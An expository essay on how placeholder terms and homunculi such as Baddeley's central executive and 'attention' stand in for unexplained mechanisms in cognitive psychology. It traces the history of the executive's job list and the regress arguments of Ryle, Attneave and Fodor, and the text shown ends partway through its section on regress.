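# Homunculi and other placeholders in cognitive theory: how to tell a mechanism from a name

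## What a placeholder is and what a mechanism is

In theories of the mind, a placeholder is a term that names a function when nobody yet knows what carries it out. "Attention", "inhibition" and "the executive" have all been used this way. A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is a placeholder that theorists have credited with the intelligence of a whole person, such as an inner viewer who looks at what the eyes deliver, or an inner controller who decides what to do next. Other terms in the same theories stand for mechanisms, which scientists can describe part by part. "The sodium channel lets sodium into the cell" and "the executive coordinates the two tasks" have the same grammar, but a biologist can explain how the channel lets sodium in, while a psychologist may not be able to explain how the executive coordinates the tasks.

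### Adding while talking

A shopper adds prices of 47 and 38 while chatting to a friend. She gets the sum right and keeps talking, perhaps pausing briefly when she carries the one. A psychologist might explain this by saying that "the executive" coordinates the two tasks. The term comes from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for a short time during a task. Their model includes a "central executive" that controls attention and the other parts. In *Exploring the Central Executive* (1996), Baddeley listed the capacity to coordinate two separate tasks first among the functions he proposed to study.

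The psychologist's answer has some content. It implies that adding and talking can conflict, that something resolves those conflicts, and that the same thing would do so if she were driving and listening to the radio. Any of these claims could turn out to be false.

The answer doesn't explain how the coordinating happens. It leaves out when the sum gets to interrupt the talk, what registers that the carried 1 is about to be forgotten, and where the digits are held in the meantime. If we replace "the executive coordinates the two tasks" with "she coordinates the two tasks", the listener loses only the hint that one part of her does it. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) argue in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* that homunculus theories in general may explain what someone controls but not how they control it.

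An experiment similar to the shopper's case shows how much the word "executive" can leave unexplained. *Investigating the episodic buffer* (Baddeley, Allen and Hitch, 2010) describes a study in which people worked down a column of digits, either adding one to or subtracting one from every digit, or alternating between the two. Alternating slowed them substantially, as expected, and a theorist would readily attribute this kind of switching to an executive. When people also had to do a second task, the largest disruption, to the experimenters' surprise, came from articulatory suppression, which means repeating something irrelevant aloud so that inner speech becomes difficult. A more demanding second task slowed people only a little further, and Baddeley and colleagues concluded that the executive's role was "rather modest". People had apparently been keeping their place by talking to themselves.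 The shopper may be unable to do the same while she talks to her friend, a possibility that "the executive coordinates the two tasks" leaves out.

### Phenomenon, mechanism and function

The phenomenon is the ability or behaviour that a theory is meant to explain. Votsis (2010), in *Making contact with observations*, recalls the distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew in the 1980s between data, which are records such as reaction times and error rates, and phenomena, which are relatively stable, general features of the world. For example, the length of the shopper's pause on one afternoon is a datum, while the phenomenon is that people can do easy sums while talking, though they do one or the other less well.

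A theorist has to specify the phenomenon before identifying its mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what belongs in the mechanism. For example, reading the price tags is part of the mechanism for adding up prices in a shop, but only part of the setting for keeping a running total while holding a conversation.

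*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) is the standard starting point. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Philosophers have since offered rival definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a minimal version that most philosophers can accept, in which parts are responsible for a phenomenon through their organised activities and interactions. That version drops the word "regular", so a mechanism that works only once still counts.

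Machamer and colleagues work through the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative, at roughly −70 millivolts. One stretch of the channel is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges.

1. A wave of positive charge spreads along the cell and repels the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew turns, which opens a pore through the membrane.
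3. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein move into the pore, and the arrangement of their charges makes it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions flow in, and the inside of the cell becomes positive, peaking at about +50 millivolts.

Each step causes the next. The verbs (repel, turn, move, flow) name activities that biologists already accept as understood, and the reader never has to suppose that the channel knows when to open. Machamer and colleagues say that such descriptions "bottom out" at the level below which members of a field see no need to go. Neurobiologists, for example, do not usually explain the sodium channel in terms of quantum physics. A psychologist can therefore give a mechanism without describing single neurons, provided that psychologists already understand the parts at the lowest level of the account.

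A mechanism depends on how its parts are organised as much as on what they are. The weight of a heap of sand, by contrast, is the sum of the weights of its grains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls properties like this aggregative. The location of a mechanism's parts and the order in which they act let it do something that no part could do alone. So a list of brain areas that become active while the shopper adds and talks would not yet describe a mechanism.

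A function is the role that a part or an activity plays in a mechanism. Letting sodium in is a function of the channel because the inflow contributes to the nerve signal. A scientist can therefore know a function without knowing the mechanism that performs it. Someone could have established that something lets sodium into the cell long before anyone knew about the channel's corkscrew and hairpin structures. A claim about function also rests on an assumption that may be wrong. Saying that the executive's function is to coordinate tasks, for example, assumes that the mind contains a mechanism with such a role in it.

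### Placeholder and homunculus

With these terms in hand, a placeholder is easy to locate. It has an entry under "function" and a blank under "mechanism".

How much the blank conceals varies enormously. "Something keeps three digits available for two seconds" asks little of whatever will one day fill it, and an engineer could suggest several devices at once. "Something decides which task matters more at the moment" asks for a grasp of the situation, of the person's goals and of what each delay would cost. A placeholder becomes a homunculus when its job calls for that much intelligence. The neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch spoke, partly in jest, of an "unconscious homunculus" that receives information, thinks and plans. *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self* (2011) glosses it as a single entity with most of the mental abilities of a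 full human being. (The distorted human figure that Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey drew to map the body onto the surface of the brain, whose history *A little man of some importance* recounts, shares only the name.)

Theories that contain a homunculus, or "little man", rarely call it that. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), a paper on how the nervous system controls movement, finds homunculi in theories that refer to a "planner" that computes the best path for a limb or a "controller" that specifies the force of each muscle. If the theory was supposed to explain how the path is computed, naming a planner only postpones the explanation. Whether this postponement can go on forever is the problem of regress, which needs a separate test.

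### Three uses of one term

A term such as "attention" can describe an ability, mark an unknown cause or make a claim about a known mechanism. Colin Cherry's 1953 experiments show all three uses. He played people two streams of speech through headphones, one to each ear, and asked them to repeat one stream aloud. They could do this, but they could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as pitch, according to the entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

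"The listener attended to the right ear" describes what happened. Such a description can be quite exact without explaining how the selecting works. The encyclopedia's entry takes attending to be mentally selecting a target in order to respond to it, and specifies each case by who attends, in what mode (by sight, by hearing, from memory), to what, and for which response. Cherry's listeners, for example, used hearing to select the words in one ear in order to repeat them.

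"Attention kept out the words in the left ear" can mean that something kept them out, that nobody yet knows what, and that "attention" is a temporary name for it. A writer who uses the word this way claims that a cause exists without saying what it is.

In 1958 Donald Broadbent went further and proposed that the auditory system can process only a limited amount at once, so an early filter blocks the unattended stream after its pitch and loudness have registered but before its meaning has. This proposal describes a mechanism because it specifies a part, an activity and a position in a sequence. An experiment could therefore count against it, but nobody could have run a comparable experiment on the explanation "attention kept the words out". In 1959 Neville Moray found that people could notice their own name in the stream they were ignoring, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that stops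 words before anyone processes their meaning. Other theorists then moved the filter to a later stage.

Writers go wrong when they move from description to mechanism without noticing, as in this example: "At a party, people attend to one voice and miss the others. Attention lets that one voice through. Because attention has a limited capacity, the other voices drop out. Anyone with a weak attention system will therefore do badly at parties." The first sentence reports an ability and the last predicts the effects of a faulty mechanism, with no experiment in between.

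In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in the research literature. They find that researchers use "attention" both for the phenomena that need explaining and for the processes meant to explain them, which produces a pseudo-explanation. Some use the word for the bottleneck in human processing and others for the means by which people cope with the bottleneck, so a reader can no longer tell whether it refers to the problem or the solution. Metaphors make it easier to slip from one use to the other. *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking* (2014) lists the filter, the spotlight, the zoom lens and the glue, and objects that none of them specifies an underlying mechanism, although Broadbent's filter did have a specified position. The paper criticizes one explanation of why people sometimes fail to see a briefly shown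 object, which is that only a degraded trace remains when attention arrives at the object's location. This explanation does not include how attention gets there or what it does on arrival.

Mistaking a placeholder for a mechanism can mislead experimenters as well as readers. In a visual search task, people look for a target among other items, such as a T among Ls. Some searches are quick however many items there are, while others slow down as items are added. Researchers long took slow search as a sign that the task requires attention, understood as a mechanism that selects items for further processing. In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Rosenholtz argues for another explanation, that human vision keeps only summary statistics of cluttered regions away from the point of gaze. A model of that loss predicts that a T among Ls will be hard to find, even though the model has no attentional mechanism.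 Researchers also tested whether tasks need attention by having people perform two visual tasks at once, and for some tasks this method gave the opposite result from search. Her results make slow search poor evidence for a selective mechanism in vision, though they don't rule one out. Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year to force herself and her colleagues to be specific.

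Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, restates an argument he first published in 2011 that psychologists who treat attention as a thing trick themselves into believing they have an explanation, and stop looking for the causes. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, would keep the word but use it only for description. "Attention is not an explainer," he writes, but the thing that needs explaining.

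### Why scientists use placeholders

Introducing a placeholder isn't a mistake in itself. Baddeley calls his early central executive "an all-powerful homunculus", and explains that it let him and his colleagues concentrate on more tractable questions about how people hold sounds and images in mind. He knew this was unsatisfactory, especially when he finished the first draft of his 1986 book and realised he had left the executive out. He planned to list the capacities the homunculus would need and explain them one at a time, until the homunculus was unnecessary.

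Naming a gap can also help scientists search for what fills it. Machamer and colleagues point out that if scientists know what kind of activity a process needs, they can look for things capable of it. Their example is the making of proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of the process that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly took place, but it had no step for putting the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had a series of differently shaped holes, and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. But although species differ greatly in their DNA, the RNA at the assembly sites was much the same in all of them, too uniform to hold the patterns for so many different proteins. Biologists later found that a separate messenger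 molecule carries the order, which is read through hydrogen bonding. The step to be explained stayed the same while the proposed mechanisms changed. Watson's proposal also shows that a detailed, intelligible mechanism can be false, when a placeholder would only have left the account incomplete.

Some researchers also defend loose terms. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), replying to Rosenholtz in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, deny that the field is in crisis and point to notable progress under the name "attention".

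A placeholder becomes dangerous when people forget that it is one. Baddeley suspects that the episodic buffer, a store he added to his model in 2000, is popular partly because it is vague, since an experimenter can always attribute a puzzling result to it. One safeguard is to choose a word that nobody could mistake for an explanation. In *Say Not "Complexity"* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that he and a colleague would say that a system "magically" performed any step they did not understand. The word reminded them that they still had work to do, whereas "complexity" or "emergence" would have felt like an answer.

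Few terms in the literature are clearly marked as placeholders, so a reader has to find out what mechanism, if any, each one refers to. The reader can do this by working through the questions below in order. Two of the questions concern artificial neural networks, where researchers also name parts and assign them functions.

1. Which jobs do theorists give the term?
2. Does the part need the very ability that they brought it in to explain?
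3. Is there evidence for the part apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain?
4. Does the name cover one thing or several?
5. Can anyone build a working model that does these jobs without an inner agent?
6. Do the parts of that model exist in the brain?
7. When researchers label a piece of a neural network's internal activity, does the label fit what that activity does?
8. When they explain a network's behaviour by a set of connected parts, how much does the explanation leave out?
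9. Should theorists keep the term, split it, replace it or drop it?

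## List the jobs the term is given: the case of the central executive

The first step in judging a placeholder is to write down every job theorists give it. Each entry needs an input, an output and a test of whether the job got done. "Hold a phone number for ten seconds" is a good entry because the input is a string of spoken digits, the output is the same digits in the same order, and anyone with the number on paper can check them. "Control behaviour" is a bad entry because it doesn't specify what the controller works on or which behaviour would show that it had failed. Most entries fall in between. Writing them out can reveal that two authors, or one author in different decades, have given the same term different jobs.

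The central executive is a good case to practise on because the researchers who proposed it have described its jobs in print for fifty years and changed them several times.

### Choosers before the executive

Older theories already needed something to make choices. Broadbent's 1958 filter let one stream of speech through, so something had to set it to the right stream. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman proposed that attention is a limited pool of effort that people divide among their activities, so something had to divide it. Between these two proposals, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described a short-term store that held information and also ran "control processes". Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, gives as examples rehearsing, choosing a strategy, and deciding how and when to respond. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) pointed out in *Working Memory* that by 1971 Atkinson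 and Shiffrin had put the store in charge of coordinating the routines people use to learn new material and retrieve old material.

If the short-term store did all this, a person with almost no short-term memory should have serious difficulties. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient who could repeat only two digits yet learned normally. In *Working Memory*, a review of the model's history, Baddeley (2012) recalls that one such patient was an efficient secretary and another ran a shop and a family.

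### Reasoning with six digits in mind

Baddeley and Hitch had no such patients to study, so they imitated the deficit in students by giving them letters or digits to remember while they did another task. If reasoning, comprehension and learning all relied on the short-term store, filling it should have severely impaired all three.

In the reasoning task, students read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", saw the letters AB, and pressed a key to mark the sentence true or false. In the comprehension task, they listened to a short passage and answered questions about its gist. In the learning task, they heard sixteen unrelated words and then wrote down as many as they could. The table gives results from four of the ten experiments in the chapter.

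| Task | Little or no load | Small load | Six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, letters held silently | 3.20 seconds | 3.31 seconds (two letters) | not part of this experiment |
| Reasoning, digits repeated aloud | 2.79 seconds | not part of this experiment | 4.27 seconds |
| Comprehension, score out of 8 | 5.9 | 5.6 (three digits) | 4.8 |
| Learning, words recalled | 31.8% | 31.2% (three digits) | 24.8% |

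Small loads had almost no effect. Six digits, which is close to the limit for many people, moderately impaired performance in all three tasks. Students who were reciting random digits at four or five a second still solved the reasoning problems, though they took about 50 per cent longer and their errors rose from 8.1 to 10.3 per cent. Most of the delay came from remembering rather than talking, since students who only repeated the word "the" needed 3.13 seconds. In the learning task, the digits did not impair recall of the last few words on the list, although according to the usual theory those words were held in the same store as the digits.

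A single store could not easily produce this pattern. If digits and reasoning shared one small space, three digits should have impaired reasoning somewhat and six should have nearly stopped it. Baddeley and Hitch instead proposed a buffer, in which people can hold a few speech sounds with little effort, and the central executive, a flexible "work space" that people can use for storing or processing. A few digits fit into the buffer, but six overflow into the work space and leave less room for reasoning. Baddeley and Hitch could also explain Shallice and Warrington's patient as having a damaged buffer and an intact executive.

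A slower response alone is not enough to show that the two tasks share a work space. In one experiment, students heard six letters before reasoning about a sentence, and the letters slowed easy and hard sentences by about the same amount. Students may have rehearsed the letters briefly before starting on the sentence, rather than doing both at once. When students had to recite digits throughout, the hard sentences (passives and negatives) slowed more than the easy ones, as expected if both tasks draw on one limited supply. Logie (2016), in *Retiring the Central Executive*, says that performance in the 1974 study dropped by the same amount however complex the other task was. That fits the experiment with the letters but not the one with the recited digits, which is the better evidence for a shared work space.

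The experiments showed that something besides the speech buffer takes part in reasoning, comprehension and learning, and that it has limits. They didn't show that it is a single part or that it controls anything. Baddeley and Hitch admitted that they had so far done little to investigate it, and wished for a technique that would block the central processor while leaving the buffers free.

### The first job list

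They gave the executive plenty to do all the same. Set out as entries, its main jobs in 1974 look like this:

| Job | Input | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the speech buffer | Items just heard or read | A rehearsal routine for those items | The person can repeat them in order |
| Recode | A long string of items | Fewer or shorter units of speech | The person can hold a longer string |
| Store the overflow | Items that don't fit in the buffer | The same items, on request | Recall succeeds, and other work slows |
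| Interpret a faded trace | Fragments of sound, plus knowledge of the task | A plausible answer | Even wrong answers are of the right kind |

One researcher had demonstrated recoding by teaching people to turn digits into alternating consonants and vowels. This made the strings pronounceable, and people could remember much longer ones. The evidence for interpretation was that people who forget a digit almost never offer a letter in its place.

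Each of the four jobs on this list has a test, which makes the list better than some later ones. The jobs differ in how much intelligence they require. An engineer could build something that loads a buffer, but interpreting a faded trace requires knowing what the experiment is about.

Something also had to divide effort between the two tasks according to the instructions, and Baddeley and Hitch did not clearly assign that job to anything. In the experiment with six letters, they told one group of students that both tasks mattered equally. These students reasoned almost as fast as usual (3.46 seconds instead of 3.27) but remembered only 3.7 of the six letters. The researchers told another group that a reasoning time would count only if recall was perfect. That group remembered 5.0 letters and slowed from 2.73 seconds to 4.73. In *Is Working Memory Still Working?* (2001), Baddeley wrote that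 the executive had implicitly been "a little man who took the important decisions" about how to use the other parts.

Until Baddeley extended it in 2000, the standard multicomponent model had three components: the executive, the phonological loop (the speech buffer together with the silent rehearsal that refreshes it) and the visuo-spatial sketchpad, which holds images and locations. The evidence for the executive's role in visual memory was thin at first. In an unpublished study that Baddeley and Hitch cite, people looked at photographs of familiar local scenes while doing sums such as 27 times 42. They could still name every scene, but they made more mistakes about whether they had seen that exact view before. Baddeley and Hitch took this as a hint that one central processor serves both words and pictures, and recommended investigating that possibility before assuming two.

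### A ragbag and four functions

For its first decade the executive was, in Baddeley's phrase, "a convenient ragbag" for awkward questions, such as what determines whether people use the loop or the sketchpad. In his 1986 book he made it more specific by borrowing Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's supervisory system, which takes over when habits cannot cope with a situation. The executive's job was now to control attention and action, and it no longer stored anything. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2025), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, explain that early experiments had given little support to the idea that storage and processing compete for the executive's resources. Treating the executive purely as a source of attention better explained which tasks interfered with which.

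By 1996, according to Logie, Baddeley was calling the central executive a "conceptual ragbag". That year he tried to break it down by asking what any adequate executive would have to be able to do, and came up with four functions. He didn't derive them from data, and in 2012 he said he had "speculated". In that later account, the functions are focusing attention, dividing it between two targets, switching between tasks, and connecting working memory with long-term memory.

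The later list includes switching between tasks, but the 1996 version instead had switching between ways of retrieving things from memory, which Baddeley studied by asking people to say letters or numbers in random order. The two jobs have different inputs and outputs. A person who switches from adding to subtracting changes what she does to a number, while a person who avoids saying "D" after "C" changes how she finds the next letter. Because both jobs are called "switching", a reader who saw only that word would miss the substitution.

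Random generation also shows why one task may need several entries. As Logie describes it, the speaker has to change retrieval strategies, suppress the familiar order of the alphabet, and keep track of which letters have come up too often. Someone who produces "A, B, C" may have failed at any of these.

Baddeley's work on focusing attention showed that a task can be difficult without relying heavily on the executive. In a study of chess, he and his colleagues asked novices and experts to remember a position or choose the next move while producing random digits, a task they assumed to load the executive heavily. Both groups did worse, whereas repeating a word aloud had no effect. Demanding second tasks also clearly interfered with learning lists of words, but they hardly reduced accuracy when people recalled the lists. So a theorist would probably be wrong to add "retrieving memories" to the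 executive's jobs just because retrieval seems complicated.

In 2021 Baddeley assessed the four functions and found their record mixed. His group had left the study of focusing mainly to other researchers. Dividing attention had proved fruitful in studies of Alzheimer's disease. Switching was "less promising", and the connection with long-term memory had forced him to add a new component to the model.

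### Parkin's attack and the defence of homunculi

The central executive was a single name for a list of unexplained abilities, so critics complained that it was little more than a label for a homunculus. Hitch and colleagues cite the neuropsychologist Alan Parkin, who made this complaint in 1998, as an example, and they concede that the concept was "wide open" to it.

Baddeley replied at the time that Parkin's criticism rested on a misconception. He argued that Parkin took the executive to be a module occupying the same area as the frontal lobes, which the theory had never claimed. Baddeley said the executive certainly existed, but as a concept, one possible way of approaching control processes that nobody was likely to understand fully in the near future.

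Baddeley's reply deals with the frontal lobes but not with the limited capacity that the model gives the executive. Experimenters assume that they can use up some of this capacity by making people count backwards in threes. That can be true only if counting backwards occupies something in people's heads, and a concept that organises a research programme has no capacity to use up. Baddeley's defence works for the executive as a heading for a list of jobs, but a critic can still ask for evidence of the limited resource.

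Baddeley also offered a more general defence in his 2001 article, that every theory has to stop somewhere. Otherwise, a psychologist explaining any experiment would also have to explain how the participants understood the instructions, how they picked a strategy and why they took part. In 2012, following Fred Attneave's 1960 paper in defence of homunculi, Baddeley wrote that a homunculus is useful as "a marker of issues requiring explanation" and harmful when people take it for the explanation. His 2021 paper adds a second condition, that somebody must eventually deal with the area the homunculus marks.

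The early central executive did poorly by these standards. For about ten years it had no agreed list of jobs, so nobody could remove one from the list. The 1996 list let researchers check whether the number of jobs assigned to the homunculus was shrinking, and within a few years it had shrunk.

### "Plus, minus, plus"

Task switching seemed to be a clear example of a job for the central executive. *Working memory and the control of action* (Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam, 2001) reports seven experiments that tested this with the columns of digits described earlier, some of which required people to alternate between adding and subtracting. The entry for switching is easy to write. The input is the operation just completed, the output is the other operation, and a correct column of answers shows that the person switched every time.

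If the executive does the switching, a demanding second task should slow people on the alternating columns in particular. Such tasks did slow people, but also on the columns that required no switching. Repeating a word aloud, which ties up the phonological loop but puts little load on the executive, mainly slowed people on the alternating columns, where they had evidently been cueing themselves with a silent "plus, minus, plus". Baddeley's 2012 review reports that when the experimenters printed the plus and minus signs on the answer sheet, repeating a word no longer slowed the alternating columns in particular, which makes this explanation convincing.

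The printed signs show which part of the job the loop had been doing. A sign only shows which operation comes next, and the person still has to change to that operation and carry it out. So "switching" in this task included at least two jobs, keeping one's place in the sequence and acting on the cue. The loop did the first unless printed signs made it unnecessary. An experimenter who treated switching as a single job would have credited the executive with both.

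The experiments did not isolate what thought of the silent chant and started it, or what turns the word "minus" into subtraction, so those parts of the job are still unassigned. But the experiments did change Baddeley's view of the loop, which he had earlier called a "slave system" of the executive and now saw as a means of controlling action. He connected this with the work of the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria, who had shown that children learn to control what they do by instructing themselves aloud, and later silently.

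The result may not extend to all task switching, because the order in these columns was perfectly regular and gave people a short phrase to rehearse. In *Role of Working Memory in Task Switching*, Vandierendonck (2012) reviewed studies in which people switch tasks while holding something in memory. Some of these studies report an interaction between switching and memory load, while others report none. Baddeley concluded in 2021 that people probably have several ways of switching tasks rather than a single executive ability for it.

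### Storage leaves and comes back

When Baddeley removed storage from the executive, he left the loop and the sketchpad as the model's only stores. This made memory for sentences hard to explain. People can repeat about five unrelated words but about fifteen if the words form a sentence, which is far more than the loop can hold. Baddeley reasoned that if the extra ten came straight from long-term memory, a patient with a severe and specific deficit in short-term memory should still be able to repeat about ten words of a sentence, but such a patient managed only about five.

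Patients with the opposite impairment raised the same problem. Two highly intelligent people with dense amnesia could repeat a short story well immediately after hearing it, but scored zero on another test of story recall after a delay. They had held the story somewhere, but neither their long-term memory nor the loop was a plausible place.

A popular test of working memory also posed a problem for the model. People read several sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each, and their scores predict how well they understand prose and solve reasoning problems. The model had no component that could hold the sentences while people worked through them.

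In 2000 Baddeley added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, rather than giving storage back to the executive. The buffer is a store of limited capacity that combines sights, sounds and meanings into single episodes. In 2012 he described it as the result of splitting the 1974 executive into an attentional system and a storage system. Hitch and colleagues likewise trace it to the storage function of 1974, which had been "omitted and ignored" in the meantime. In the job list, "store the overflow" belonged to the executive in 1974, to no component in 1986, and to the episodic buffer from 2000 on. The facts that needed explaining had not changed much. A theorist who checks only a current list can miss a job that disappeared because theorists stopped mentioning it.

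Moving a job can make it easier to test, even though it does not explain how the job gets done. Baddeley at first assumed that the executive handled binding, which means joining features such as "red" and "square" into one remembered object. In his 2000 diagram, he made everything entering the buffer pass through the executive so that experiments could show whether other routes existed. He and his colleagues then asked people to remember coloured shapes while counting backwards. If the executive did the binding, counting should have hurt memory for combinations more than memory for colours or shapes alone.

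Hitch and colleagues pooled five experiments with 112 participants and found that the harder counting task did not disrupt memory for combinations more than memory for single features. Accuracy fell by 14 per cent for colours, 14 per cent for shapes and 12 per cent for combinations. Nelson Cowan, who has a rival model of working memory, has argued that accuracy fell proportionally more for combinations. Hitch and colleagues reply that his calculation uses a score that can produce extreme values for individual participants. On their evidence, binding features when they are first seen is largely automatic, and they redrew the model so that the loop and the sketchpad feed the buffer directly.

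The executive kept a related job. When people saw coloured shapes one after another, counting backwards impaired memory for every shape except the latest. The executive therefore seems to be important for keeping earlier objects intact as new ones arrive, but to play little part in taking in a new object.

### The list in 2025

Hitch and colleagues published the longest list so far in response to Logie's proposal to retire the executive. Anyone who wants to replace it, they argue, will need to account for all of these functions:

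- in perception: alerting, engaging, disengaging, focusing, spreading and zooming attention
- in cognition: planning, coordinating, switching, updating, refreshing, monitoring and reacting
- in emotion: monitoring, activating, inhibiting and reacting
- in action: setting and monitoring goals, initiating, coordinating, inhibiting and updating

The list has 23 entries and 17 different verbs. Hitch and colleagues acknowledge that the entries overlap, say that researchers have studied few of the functions adequately, and do not regard the list as definitive. They offer it to give an intuitive idea of how much an executive does. They still maintain that the executive works as one unified resource of limited capacity, and cite its association with conscious awareness as the sign of this.

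The entries vary widely in completeness. "Refreshing" is nearly complete: a fading item goes in and comes out restored, and memory for the early items in a series shows whether it worked. Hitch and colleagues also have good evidence about how people direct refreshing. When they told participants that the first item in a series would earn a larger reward, participants remembered that item better and the others worse, while the total amount remembered stayed the same. This looks like the job that was not clearly assigned to any component in 1974, when an instruction changed how students divided their effort between letters and sentences. Fifty years later, that job has a defined input (the value of each item), a measurable output and a proposed means (refreshing the valuable item more often).

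For "planning", the list does not specify what a plan starts from, what form it takes, or how an experimenter would tell a failure to plan from a failure to carry out the plan. "Monitoring" appears under three headings, and each time the list needs to specify what is monitored and against what standard, since whatever monitors an action has to register that the action is going wrong. "Reacting" is broad enough to include reflexes such as the knee jerk.

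It is therefore hard to say whether the growth from four functions to 23 is progress or decline. The longer list is a more accurate record of what the term covers, and it gives anyone who proposes a replacement a definite target. But it is less specific than the 1974 list, in which every job had a test. For now, Hitch and colleagues compare the executive to a national government, which delegates routine business and steps in when something unexpected happens. A government can decide what counts as unexpected because it is made up of people, and Hitch and colleagues recognise that their comparison doesn't explain limited attention and awareness "in strictly mechanistic terms".

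## Check for regress: does the part need the ability it explains?

A government can make decisions because its ministers could already do so before they took office, but an executive in the head can't be explained this way. If it can coordinate two tasks only because something inside it coordinates them, that something needs an executive of its own, and so on without end, which philosophers call a regress. To check for one, the reader takes a job from the list and asks whether the proposed part could do it without already having the ability the theorist set out to explain.

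### The viewer of the inner picture

In 1603 the astronomer Johannes Kepler gave the first correct account of how light travels through the human eye. The lens projects a small, upside-down image of the world onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Kepler wondered why the world doesn't look upside down. He looked for a second place inside the eye where the rays might cross and turn the image upright, but found none. René Descartes later mounted a real eye in a piece of card, looked at its retina from behind, and saw that the image was inverted.

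Keil (2010), in *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluß* ("On the homunculus fallacy"), points out that the puzzle arises only for someone who assumes that something inside the person looks at the retinal image, and nothing does. Even the light in the picture Descartes saw is not the light used for seeing, since an outside observer sees the light that the retina reflects, while retinal cells respond only to the light they absorb.

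Descartes partly noticed the problem. He wrote that if seeing depended on the image's resemblance to the object, there would have to be more eyes in the brain. Yet he also made the soul an inner viewer by arguing that the images from the two eyes must merge in the pineal gland, a single organ deep in the brain, so that the soul would not receive two images of one thing.

The argument against such a viewer goes like this, with the shopper from the earlier example looking at a price tag:

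1. The shopper sees the price tag because an image of it forms inside her and an inner viewer sees that image.
2. Nothing can see unless it contains a viewer that sees an inner image.
3. The inner viewer sees, so it contains a second viewer, which contains a third, and so on without end.
4. Each viewer can see only if the next one does, and nobody's head contains an endless series of viewers.
5. Therefore the shopper can't see the price tag.

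The shopper plainly can see it, so a premise must be false. The regress is fatal because of the premise that nothing can see unless it contains a viewer that sees. Without that premise, the shopper might contain one viewer that sees in some other way, and the series would stop there. The theorist would still have to explain how that viewer sees and why the shopper couldn't see that way herself, so the explanation would be unfinished, but not impossible.

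### What controls the controller?

The same argument applies to control if we replace "see" with "coordinate two tasks". To decide whether the sum may interrupt the conversation, the shopper's executive must keep track of both and give each enough attention, which is already coordinating two tasks. If nothing can coordinate tasks unless a part of it coordinates them, the executive needs an executive of its own. The Principia Cybernetica Web gives a similar example, in which the mind is a control centre that issues directions to pilots. Whoever sits in the centre must observe the situation and reason about it, but reasoning is what the centre was supposed to explain.

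Psychologists have long known about this problem. In 1980 the AI researcher Allen Newell called banishing the homunculus a major item on cognitive psychology's agenda, and remarked that many models rename it the "executive". Nizami (2017) quotes him in *Reductionism ad absurdum* and thinks the remark is still true.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its most general form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against what he called the Intellectualist Legend, the belief that a person must first think about how to act in order to act intelligently. Tanney (2009) restates his objection in *Ryle’s Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*. People also deliberate, calculate and follow rules intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required an intelligent act of deliberation beforehand, nobody could begin. So people must be able to act intelligently without deliberating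 first.

Tanney applies this to a model of decision-making from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. In the model, a person considers the options, predicts the probable consequences of each, ranks the consequences, and chooses according to the ranking and the probabilities. Fodor admits that someone could follow all these steps with superstitious beliefs, perverse preferences or unsound calculations. The steps alone therefore don't make a choice rational, and following them well requires the rationality they were supposed to explain.

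In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced the name "homunculus fallacy" for "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". His definition concerns the words a theorist uses, so it also covers cases that carry no risk of regress. For example, someone may say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but an engineer can explain the thermostat without mentioning wants. Keil therefore advises critics to look at what a writer claims to have explained rather than at the vocabulary. He quotes a narrower definition by Gareth Evans, in which the fallacy is to explain how a person relates to outside objects by an inner situation with the same essential features. Descartes's theory fits this definition because the soul is related to the image in the pineal gland as the shopper is to the price tag.

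### Giving the little man less to do

In the paper that Baddeley later drew on, the psychologist Fred Attneave replied in 1960 that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". He wrote that theorists could even place one homunculus inside another, provided that each had some functions that the next smaller one lacked. This rejects the premise that causes the regress, because the inner part no longer needs the whole ability.

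In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) describes a little man in the head who keeps a library. When a person wants to tie her shoes, the little man takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand", and presses a button labeled with the same words. The button sets off wheels and levers that move the hand. Fodor suggests that if grasping a shoelace seems too complicated for one button, the little man can telephone a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose own workers look for traces of shoelace and bend the fingers.

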